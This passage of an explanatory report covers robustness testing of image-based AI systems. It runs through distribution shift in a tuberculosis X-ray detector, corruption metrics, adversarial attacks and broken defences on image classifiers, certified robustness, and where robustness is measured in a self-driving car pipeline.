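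The title of the journal version, by Sathitratanacheewin, Sunanta and Pongpirul (2020), attributes the limited performance to "dataset distribution shift", a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The data did shift here, but the task changed as well. The American dataset had no label for tuberculosis, so the researchers counted as positive all 51,760 images with any of fourteen abnormalities, including hernias and enlarged hearts.

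On that test, a perfect tuberculosis detector would give a high score to every X-ray with tuberculosis and the same low score to all the others. If 2% of the abnormal X-rays showed tuberculosis and none of the normal ones did, it would rank the abnormal image higher in 2% of comparisons and tie in the other 98%. Its AUROC would be 0.02 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.51, well below the real network's 0.705. The network's score is therefore very weak evidence of how well it finds tuberculosis in American patients.

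Doctors' scores also fall when the task changes. In *A deep learning-based algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis detection in chest radiography*, five lung specialists had AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.995 when they separated X-rays showing tuberculosis from normal ones. When the negatives also included other abnormalities, the range fell to 0.843 to 0.888.

The initial AUROC of 0.850 is also uncertain. If the 66 test images were evenly divided between the two classes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.94. So the drop could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.24, even if the task had stayed the same.

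Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of the shift. *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* also used the Shenzhen images for training, but tested on an American dataset with real tuberculosis labels, where a combination of several networks achieved an AUROC of 0.880. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared nine networks and four combinations and highlighted the one that did best on the American images. In contrast, *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* (Karki, Kantipudi and colleagues, 2022) found a steep drop with the task unchanged. Its network distinguished drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis with an AUROC of 0.85 when the same data were repeatedly split into training and test sets, but only 0.65 on unseen data. Moving to new data can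 clearly reduce accuracy a lot, but the Shenzhen study discussed above is weak evidence of how much.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robust" has no usable meaning until the tester has answered two questions. "Robustness of what" asks which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and "robustness to what" asks which changes it has to withstand. They build on the work of Freiesleben and Grote, who also include a tolerance threshold in their account of robustness. These elements fit into one condition:

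M(D) − M(δ(D)) ≤ τ for every δ in Δ

Here D is the ordinary test data, M is the metric, Δ is the list of changes, δ is one of those changes, and τ is the largest loss the tester will accept. In the kidney study, Δ contains every pixel change up to a given strength, and the tester searches it for a damaging one. In the tuberculosis study, Δ contains a single change of dataset, so the tester doesn't need to search. Neither study sets a τ, so each can report how much AUROC fell but not whether its network is robust.

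Both studies use AUROC for M, which is convenient for comparing networks but, as with the melanoma detectors, doesn't depend on the decision threshold a hospital uses. Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul set the threshold at 0.90, which gave a recall of 72% and a specificity of 82% in Shenzhen. Suppose a new X-ray machine produces slightly paler images, and every patient's score falls by 0.05. The patients' ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But the network now clears every patient whose score used to be between 0.90 and 0.95, including some who have tuberculosis.

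The comparison is less convincing on the second question. Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference in tests to context, because they consider attacks a plausible risk in digital pathology and expect the X-ray network to face new populations. But each team also chose its test to suit what it wanted to study. An attacker could alter an X-ray file too, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers.

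Tissue slides also vary from hospital to hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines ten large networks that developers pre-train on many slides and then adapt to particular tasks. Only one network's internal representation reflected the type of cancer more strongly than the hospital the slide came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising these results, reports that researchers could identify the hospital from the representation with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the networks. This is dangerous if one hospital contributes most of the examples of some cancer, because the network may then learn to recognise the hospital's staining instead of the tumour.

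So the kidney network needs a test at new hospitals as well as a test under attack. It has already had a limited version of the first test, because its AUROC of 0.960 was measured on slides from Aachen rather than from the archive that supplied the training slides. The reported drops are relative to that figure, so they measure only the additional effect of the attack.

### How use case, data and model narrow the list

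No one can test every possible change, so Tamponi and colleagues propose three "contextual drivers" for choosing the relevant ones.

The use case, meaning the field, the task and the place where the system will work, removes the most from the list. A pathology laboratory, for example, has no fog or snow. The use case also adds changes that a general image test would lack, such as different stains, scanners and surgical techniques for tissue slides. For CT scans, Tamponi and colleagues mention scanner model, patient size and radiation dose, drawing on Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 274 records on robustness in healthcare. For the tuberculosis network, an important change would be a move from hospital patients to community screening. Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul expect a network trained on hospital patients to be better at detecting severe cases, so it might miss the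 early ones that screening is meant to find.

The changes to test depend on the type of data and how the system prepares it. Images can become noisy or blurred, while text can contain typing errors or unusual wording. The Shenzhen X-rays were JPEG files that the researchers shrank before giving them to the network, so the tests should include compression and loss of detail. In the kidney study, software standardised the colours of each slide before the network received it. A tester who wants to know whether a new stain causes errors should therefore change the colours before that step. Changing them afterwards could give the network images that it would never receive from the complete system.

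The third driver, the model, seems to narrow the list of tests least. It affects which tests are possible. The main attack on the kidney network follows gradients, which measure how the error changes as each pixel changes, and a decision tree doesn't provide them in a usable form. The model also affects how much damage a change to the input does. But the researchers found the difference between ResNet and the vision transformer only by attacking both, so a tester can't skip the attack because of the choice of model. Even for the same design, results don't carry over between tasks. The weak attack lowered ResNet's AUROC by 0.041 on kidney tumours and by 0.402 on stomach tumours.

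### Measures for accidental change

Once the list is settled, the tester needs a way to summarise the results. Attacks have their own scores, such as the share of attempts that succeed. For accidental changes, the usual measures are these:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Absolute drop | M₀ − M₁ |
| Relative drop | (M₀ − M₁) / M₀ |
| Mean corruption error | Average error over every type and severity of corruption |
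| Worst-group performance | Lowest value of the metric for any subgroup or site |

M₀ is the metric on ordinary data, and M₁ is the same metric after the change. The relative drop can be misleading for AUROC because random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0. The tuberculosis network's AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.705, a relative drop of 17%, but the network lost 41% of its advantage over guessing.

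Mean corruption error is the usual measure on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of everyday photographs degraded by software. *BIRD* (2025) lists its four categories of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, each at five levels of severity. Worst-group performance is more common for naturally occurring shifts, such as those in the WILDS collection of datasets. Some WILDS tests use places absent from training, such as new hospitals, and others change the mix of subgroups. Medicine also has specialised benchmarks, such as PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

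The choice of measure can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose a health service is comparing two tuberculosis detectors, A and B. On ordinary X-rays, A has a recall of 95% and B 82%. The service tries both at three new hospitals with equal numbers of tuberculosis patients. A's recall is 94%, 93% and 68%, and B's is 75%, 73% and 71%. On X-rays artificially blurred at three levels of severity, A misses 6%, 10% and 35% of cases, and B misses 19%, 20% and 21%.

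| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall at the new hospitals | 85% | 73% | A |
| Absolute drop in recall | 10 points | 9 points | B |
| Relative drop in recall | 10.5% | 11.0% | A |
| Recall at the worst hospital | 68% | 71% | B |
| Mean error over the blur levels | 17% | 20% | A |
| Error at the strongest blur | 35% | 21% | B |

The relative drop also depends on whether the service counts the cases found or the cases missed. B is far more robust by missed cases, because its share of them grows by only half, from 18% to 27%, while A's triples, from 5% to 15%.

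If all three hospitals have to use the same detector, A finds more of the patients. The third hospital would be slightly better off with B, and it should find out why A does so badly there. For both decisions, the recall at each hospital is more useful than any of the drops. The worst-site figure needs some caution, because the lowest of 34 results from small sites will look bad partly by chance.

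### Whether artificial corruptions predict real ones

Blurring a thousand X-rays with software takes minutes, while collecting a thousand from a new hospital can take months. It would be very useful if results on the quick test predicted results on the slow one. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to ordinary street photographs, at the middle level of severity, and compared each network's scores on these images with its scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

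The correlation between the average artificial score and the real score was 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from this that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones. But the correlations for individual corruptions varied widely. Artificial snow had a correlation of 0.867 with real snow, but artificial fog had only 0.349 with real fog, and artificial brightness had 0.270 with real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

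The frost result suggests that the average may not predict real scores by imitating bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate scores rather than drops in score, and a network that is good at labelling streets will tend to score well in both tests whether or not it is especially robust. A correlation of 0.759 is good enough for picking promising candidates, but it leaves about 42% of the variation in real scores unexplained, so a developer can't use it to work out how often a particular network will fail in fog.

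Evidence from image classification is less favourable. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers trained in different ways and found that they ranked differently on ImageNet-C than under natural shifts. The researchers treat this result cautiously because it rests on one training run per condition. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that model rankings can change with the severity of a corruption, including on ImageNet-C, and that a global average hides this. The blur results for detectors A and B are an invented example of the same problem.

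Improvements can also be smaller on real data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared controlled datasets, in which researchers create the shift, with real ones, including tissue slides from different hospitals. Pre-training raised the average score of one network, ResNet50, by 22.5 points on the controlled datasets and 15.2 points on the real ones, so a developer who tested only on the controlled datasets would have overestimated the gain. The controlled shifts cover more than blur and noise, so this is only indirect evidence about artificial corruptions. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes artificial corruptions and natural shifts as "complementary axes of robustness", and the evidence mostly supports testing both.

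### The case for a shared minimum test

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that a system can be robust in one context and fragile in another, so they want standards to add requirements for each domain to a common core. They say the European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of requirements that apply to all systems, with additions for a sector only when strictly necessary.

One argument for shared requirements is that nearly every system that reads images will encounter noise, blur, compression and a new camera or scanner. If each provider chooses which changes to test, it can leave out those its system handles badly, and buyers can't compare the results. A common test would reduce both problems.

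*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much such a test might cover. Of the 40 perturbations in its benchmark for medical images, 28 are specific to medicine, and a test with only the 12 basic ones would miss them. When the task was answering questions about images, the medical models' performance dropped by less than 20%, while that of Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, dropped by 54%. Cui and colleagues argue that their results support tests specific to medicine, although the size of the drop doesn't show which model answered more questions correctly afterwards.

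Both positions can be right, because one concerns a shared score and the other a shared procedure. No single robustness score means the same thing for a tuberculosis detector and a shoplifting camera, because their errors cause different harms and the changes they must withstand differ. But a shared procedure could still require every provider of an image system to test at a site that supplied no training data, keep the task and labels the same, and report the results for each site. The Shenzhen study would have failed that requirement because its labels differed, and its drop in AUROC would have been much easier to interpret if they had been the same.

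A shared list of corruptions is harder to justify if it also sets their severity, because the right levels depend on the use. A level of blur that leaves a stop sign legible might hide a small spot in an image of a lung. Experts in each field would have to set the levels, even if the types of corruption were the same for everyone. If the list is published, developers may also be tempted to train on exactly those corruptions. *BIRD* addresses this by training some of its models on 15 types of corruption and testing them on four others, one from each category. An assessor could similarly keep a few corruptions secret until the test.

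## Image classifiers under deliberate attack

An image classifier's score under deliberate attack depends partly on how well the tester searches for changes that make the model err. A set of artificially blurred X-rays, by contrast, gives the same score no matter who runs the test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages a model's accuracy over the types and severities of everyday corruptions. For attacks, it counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every permitted change. A high score under attack can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the tester's attack was weak.

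### The threat model and the perturbation budget

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack), such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, so researchers who propose a defence usually test it against untargeted attacks.

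In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker can typically only submit inputs and observe outputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that researchers have used these terms for slightly different situations. They suggest listing exactly what the attacker can see, such as the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any random numbers the model uses. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing effort, because a model is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

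The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change the image. Two kinds are common:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε (a limit on each value)

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε (a limit on the total change)

Here δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most computers store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a per-value budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to 8 levels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a popular test set of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. A total budget of 0.5 would let the attacker change every value by about 2 levels, or a single value by about 127. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

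Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all δ within the budget

For image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, the bracket equals 1 if the model f is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, a single successful change makes the image count as an error.

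### Why every measured figure is an upper bound

If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction, each value can take up to 17 levels, so a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Since testers can't try every variant, they run a set of attacks and count the images on which every attack fails.

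Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A succeeds on 400 of these, attack B on 700, and both on 350.

| | Attack succeeds on | Still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 400 | 550 | 55% |
| Attack B | 700 | 250 | 25% |
| A and B together | 400 + 700 − 350 = 750 | 200 | 20% |

A real attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works on a given image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. This gives a robustness of 20%, whereas averaging the two results would give 40% and reporting B alone would give 25%.

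A third attack could succeed on some of the remaining 200 images, but it couldn't undo any of the 750 successes. So 20% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for these images. The same applies to the kidney-tumour study, which relied mainly on one attack.

A confidence interval doesn't account for this problem. For attack A alone, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 51.9% to 58.1%, which excludes the combined figure of 20%. Testing A on a hundred times as many images would narrow the interval around 55%, but a stronger attack would still show that figure to be wrong.

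Attack success rates also need a stated denominator. Attack B succeeds on 70% of all images, but on 73.7% of those the model originally classified correctly.

### How defences passed weak tests

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow gradients, as the main attack on the kidney network did. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point within the budget and repeats one step:

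xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

L is the loss, which measures the model's error, and ∇L is its gradient. The attack moves every value by α in the direction that should increase the loss, and Proj then moves any value outside the budget back to the limit.

A defence can block this search without making the model more robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which give the attack no useful direction to search in. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

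One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so ordinary gradients are zero or undefined. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. They reported 80% accuracy under attack at a budget of about 8/255.

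Athalye and colleagues used the encoding to compute the model's output, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp to compute the gradients. Accuracy under attack fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the model less accurate under attack.

In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples built on another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

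Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier still got 32.8% of the originally correct images right. The designers dismissed an attack over more of the possible resizings as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues optimised their changes to the images over the whole range of random resizings and reduced accuracy to 0%.

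Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including random search succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, but said the list might be incomplete. Some researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because obfuscated gradients do not always produce the signs.

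By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack, which is meant to target that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Almost all had already been through such a test, but the designers had often reused an attack written for an earlier defence.

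One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations remain, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. The designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

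Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the model's scores changed too much. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that rate to zero by building adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise.

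Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. They say some of the underlying ideas may still be useful, but their results show that a tester can follow the recommended procedure and still be wrong by 50 points.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

This is a problem for standard testing, because people who didn't invent a test must be able to repeat it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune.

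The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. The first uses the standard loss, which has a known weakness. If a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but its probabilities become so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradients to zero. The second version therefore uses a loss in which the scale cancels out. Its basic form is

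DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. A positive value means that the model has misclassified the image.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it can work even when gradients are useless. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, and an image counts against the model in the final score if any attack succeeds on it, as in the example with A and B.

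Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. It fixes the budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It excludes three kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. A provider whose system works in one of these ways can't rely on AutoAttack alone.

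The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It automatically flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, so that researchers can try other attacks on them.

### Where the leaderboard stands

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench for a budget of 8/255 includes these models:

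| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Top-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

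The best result has risen by about 30 points since 2018, but the top-ranked model still misclassifies more than a quarter of small photographs under changes most people would hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best known robust accuracy is only 42.66%. No entry in the CIFAR-10 table is newer than 2024, which could mean progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

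The MeanSparse entry shows why the last column matters. MeanSparse is added to a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features. When added to the top-ranked model, it seemed to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, however, robust accuracy was 73.10%, slightly lower than without it. The same happened with an older CIFAR-10 model and the best CIFAR-100 model. The automatic flag gave no warning for MeanSparse, although it did for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE.

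A robust accuracy figure can therefore become outdated even if the model has not changed. Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act as accepting some residual risk from attacks, partly because attackers keep adapting. But if a provider reports a robust accuracy figure in the instructions for use, deployers also need to know which attacks the provider tested and when.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

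A defended model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 defended models from the leaderboard with that of undefended models. The average loss relative to the best undefended model was smallest on CIFAR-10 with a total budget of 0.5, at 7.7 points, and largest on CIFAR-100, at 29.5 points.

These comparisons overstate the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the best undefended model may also have a better design or more training data. When Bunzel compared models with the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel also names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, but the adapted attack has since lowered that figure.

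Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks the system. Suppose a buyer is choosing between the top-ranked model and the undefended one in the table, and a share q of the images have been attacked. The top-ranked model is correct more often if

73.71 × q > (94.78 − 93.68) × (1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 1.5%. Against the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, with an ordinary accuracy of 99.5%, q would have to be above about 7.3%, assuming that this model also drops to 0% under attack. If an attacker's successes do more harm than ordinary mistakes, the defended model is worth using at a lower q.

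### What critics say about AutoAttack

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, uses two simpler attacks instead of AutoAttack as its main test. It reports that AutoAttack pushed the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training below 10%, so the test hardly distinguished between them. This is a good reason to use a weaker attack when studying how ordinary models differ, but not when testing security, because an attacker would use the stronger one.

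*Beyond Accuracy* also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability would matter if the system included a detector, but the tester would then have to attack the detector too. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke shows how misleading a test can be without that step. The dependence on resolution is a problem for comparing systems. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, so a limit of 4/255 doesn't represent the same difficulty at every resolution.

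Other work tests the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives each gradient-based attack the same number of computations and compares the size of its successful changes with the smallest successful change found by any tested attack. This exposes attacks that are unnecessarily weak, but AttackBench can't detect a small change that every tested attack misses.

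### Proving that no attack exists

If a tester can prove that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer for an image, the image counts as robust, even against attacks that haven't been invented yet. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Formal verification uses the model's equations to prove that no change to an image within set limits will make the model misclassify it. A simple version gives each pixel value a range and calculates the range of every later value in the network. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

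These ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two internal values a and b both equal the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct class wins by a − b + 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, but a method that treats a and b as independent gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it can't rule out an error. An exact method would track such connections, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that exact methods do not scale to sufficiently large models. They also find that proofs often underestimate robustness, especially if the developer did not train the model with the proof in mind.

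When a developer does, the two bounds can almost meet. RobustBench includes a small five-layer network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, which leaves only 40 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images undecided. But the network's ordinary accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the top-ranked model, so few people would want to use it.

### Randomised smoothing

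Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models because it does not analyse their internal calculations. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the most common answer with probability p, above one half, a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 guarantees that this answer stays the same for every change with a total size ‖δ‖₂ below

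R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap so much that no model can treat them very differently. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls from p to

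Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

This reaches one half when ‖δ‖₂ equals R.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. For an attack of size 1, the worst-case probability is Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, which is above 50%, so the answer stays the same.

Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a certified radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 5 levels out of 255 per value. The leaderboard allows attackers to change each value by up to 8 levels, which can add up to a change of total size 1.74, beyond what this radius guarantees. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than one level per value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly finds that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

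More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the image harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise is half the distance between black and white, and a model that must classify such images usually loses ordinary accuracy.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to estimate p from repeated runs. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the tester needs at least 688 runs on one image, even if every run gives the same answer. That is nearly 7 million runs for the CIFAR-10 test set. The provider also has to keep the noise and the voting in the finished system, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original model. The vote could be consistently wrong, so certified accuracy should count only the images that the vote classifies correctly.

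*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, also lists published attacks on certified defences. One of them, Shadow Attack, makes changes that are larger than the certificate covers but are smooth and still look natural, so it does not disprove the theorem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

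### Whether small pixel changes are a useful test

Many real attacks do not stay within a budget of 8 levels per pixel. White tape on a dark part of a sign could change some pixels by 200 levels while leaving most of the image alone. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 levels makes little difference to a human viewer but exceeds the budget, and shifting the image sideways by one pixel can exceed it at every sharp edge. An attacker who wants a dangerous object to pass as harmless also has no reason to hide the change if nobody is looking at the image.

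Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". The argument for keeping the test is that it gives every tester the same clearly defined set of changes, none of which should alter the correct answer. It exposed the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020, which a looser test might have missed. If a model can't withstand these changes, a claim that it resists attack in general is false.

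"Necessary" is still too strong for some systems. It is accurate when an attacker can alter the image file, such as one they upload, because anyone who can make large changes to the file can also make small ones. An attacker who can only put tape on a sign can't control each pixel. A model that fails the pixel test could therefore still be hard to attack with tape, and passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will resist tape. Tamponi and colleagues go further and doubt that attacks always matter, giving the example of an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

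A provider also cannot assume that protection against one kind of change extends to another. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on changes with a per-value limit gives limited protection under other limits, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the same point about adversarial training in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite studies in which such training also helped against unfamiliar changes. The pixel test may therefore provide some indirect evidence about other changes, but a provider whose likely attackers use tape still has to test with tape.

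The pixel test is therefore a sensible minimum for systems that accept image files from outsiders, such as an upload filter. For a street camera, it mainly helps the provider compare models before testing the changes an attacker could make to the scene.

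## A self-driving car and the place where robustness is measured

A tester can put tape on stop signs and measure how often a sign recogniser errs, but whether the car stops also depends on several other components. In a typical self-driving car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) supply data to a perception model, which detects the objects around the car. A tracker links these detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes. A person in the driver's seat may also be supervising. A tester can measure robustness at any of these points, but the result at one point can be a poor predictor of the result at the next.

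| Where | What a metric shows | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | How much noise, glare or dirt reaches the software | Whether any decision changes | Low, apart from recording bad weather |
| Perception model | Share of objects detected, by type and distance | How long each error lasts and whether the object matters | Low, with labelled recordings |
| Tracker | How long the car loses an object, and errors in its predicted path | Whether the car could still react in time | Moderate, since people must label whole sequences |
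| Planning and braking | Collisions and traffic violations in simulation | Whatever the simulator gets wrong | Moderate |
| Whole vehicle | What the car does on a track or road | Rare situations, and often the cause of a failure | High |
| Human supervisor | Attention and reaction time | How attention fades after months without incident | Moderate |
| Fleet in service | Failures in real traffic | Errors that supervisors corrected | Very high, and the public shares the risk |

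*AD²* (2026) distinguishes two ways of running such tests. In an open-loop test, the tester replays a recorded drive, so the car's decisions have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what happens next, so a car that brakes late is closer to the obstacle in the next frame. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a car in a closed loop can compensate for an error by replanning. An open-loop test would still count that error.

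### The same miss rate in two cars

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and the car fails to brake for the object after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the object in all five frames of a given run is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. A three-second approach at 20 frames per second has 60 frames, so a run of five misses can start at many points, but the chance of at least one such run is only about 1 in 2,000.

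Now suppose the detector finds nine objects out of ten in every frame and never finds the tenth, perhaps because it is a person pushing a bicycle. The model metric, the miss rate per frame, is still 10%, but the car now fails for 10% of objects, about 200 times as often as before.

Real detectors are probably somewhere in between. If c is the probability that a miss follows a miss, a given run of five frames fails with probability

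0.1 × c⁴

When c is 0.8, this is about 4%. A tester can estimate c from the same recordings that produced the 10%, with almost no extra work, so there is little excuse for reporting the miss rate alone.

### Which errors reach the brakes

It also matters which object the detector misses. *EPSM* (2025) describes a junction where the perception system fails to detect one car coming from the left, which leads to a collision. F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the paper's new score, which accounts for the danger from each object, fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The scenario is meant to demonstrate the new score, and *EPSM* accepts that ordinary performance and safety correlate strongly in most scenarios, but people can get hurt in the exceptions.

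A score of this kind needs evidence that it predicts what the car does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cautions that its score covers only perception and can't guarantee that the car is safe, because prediction and planning are equally important.

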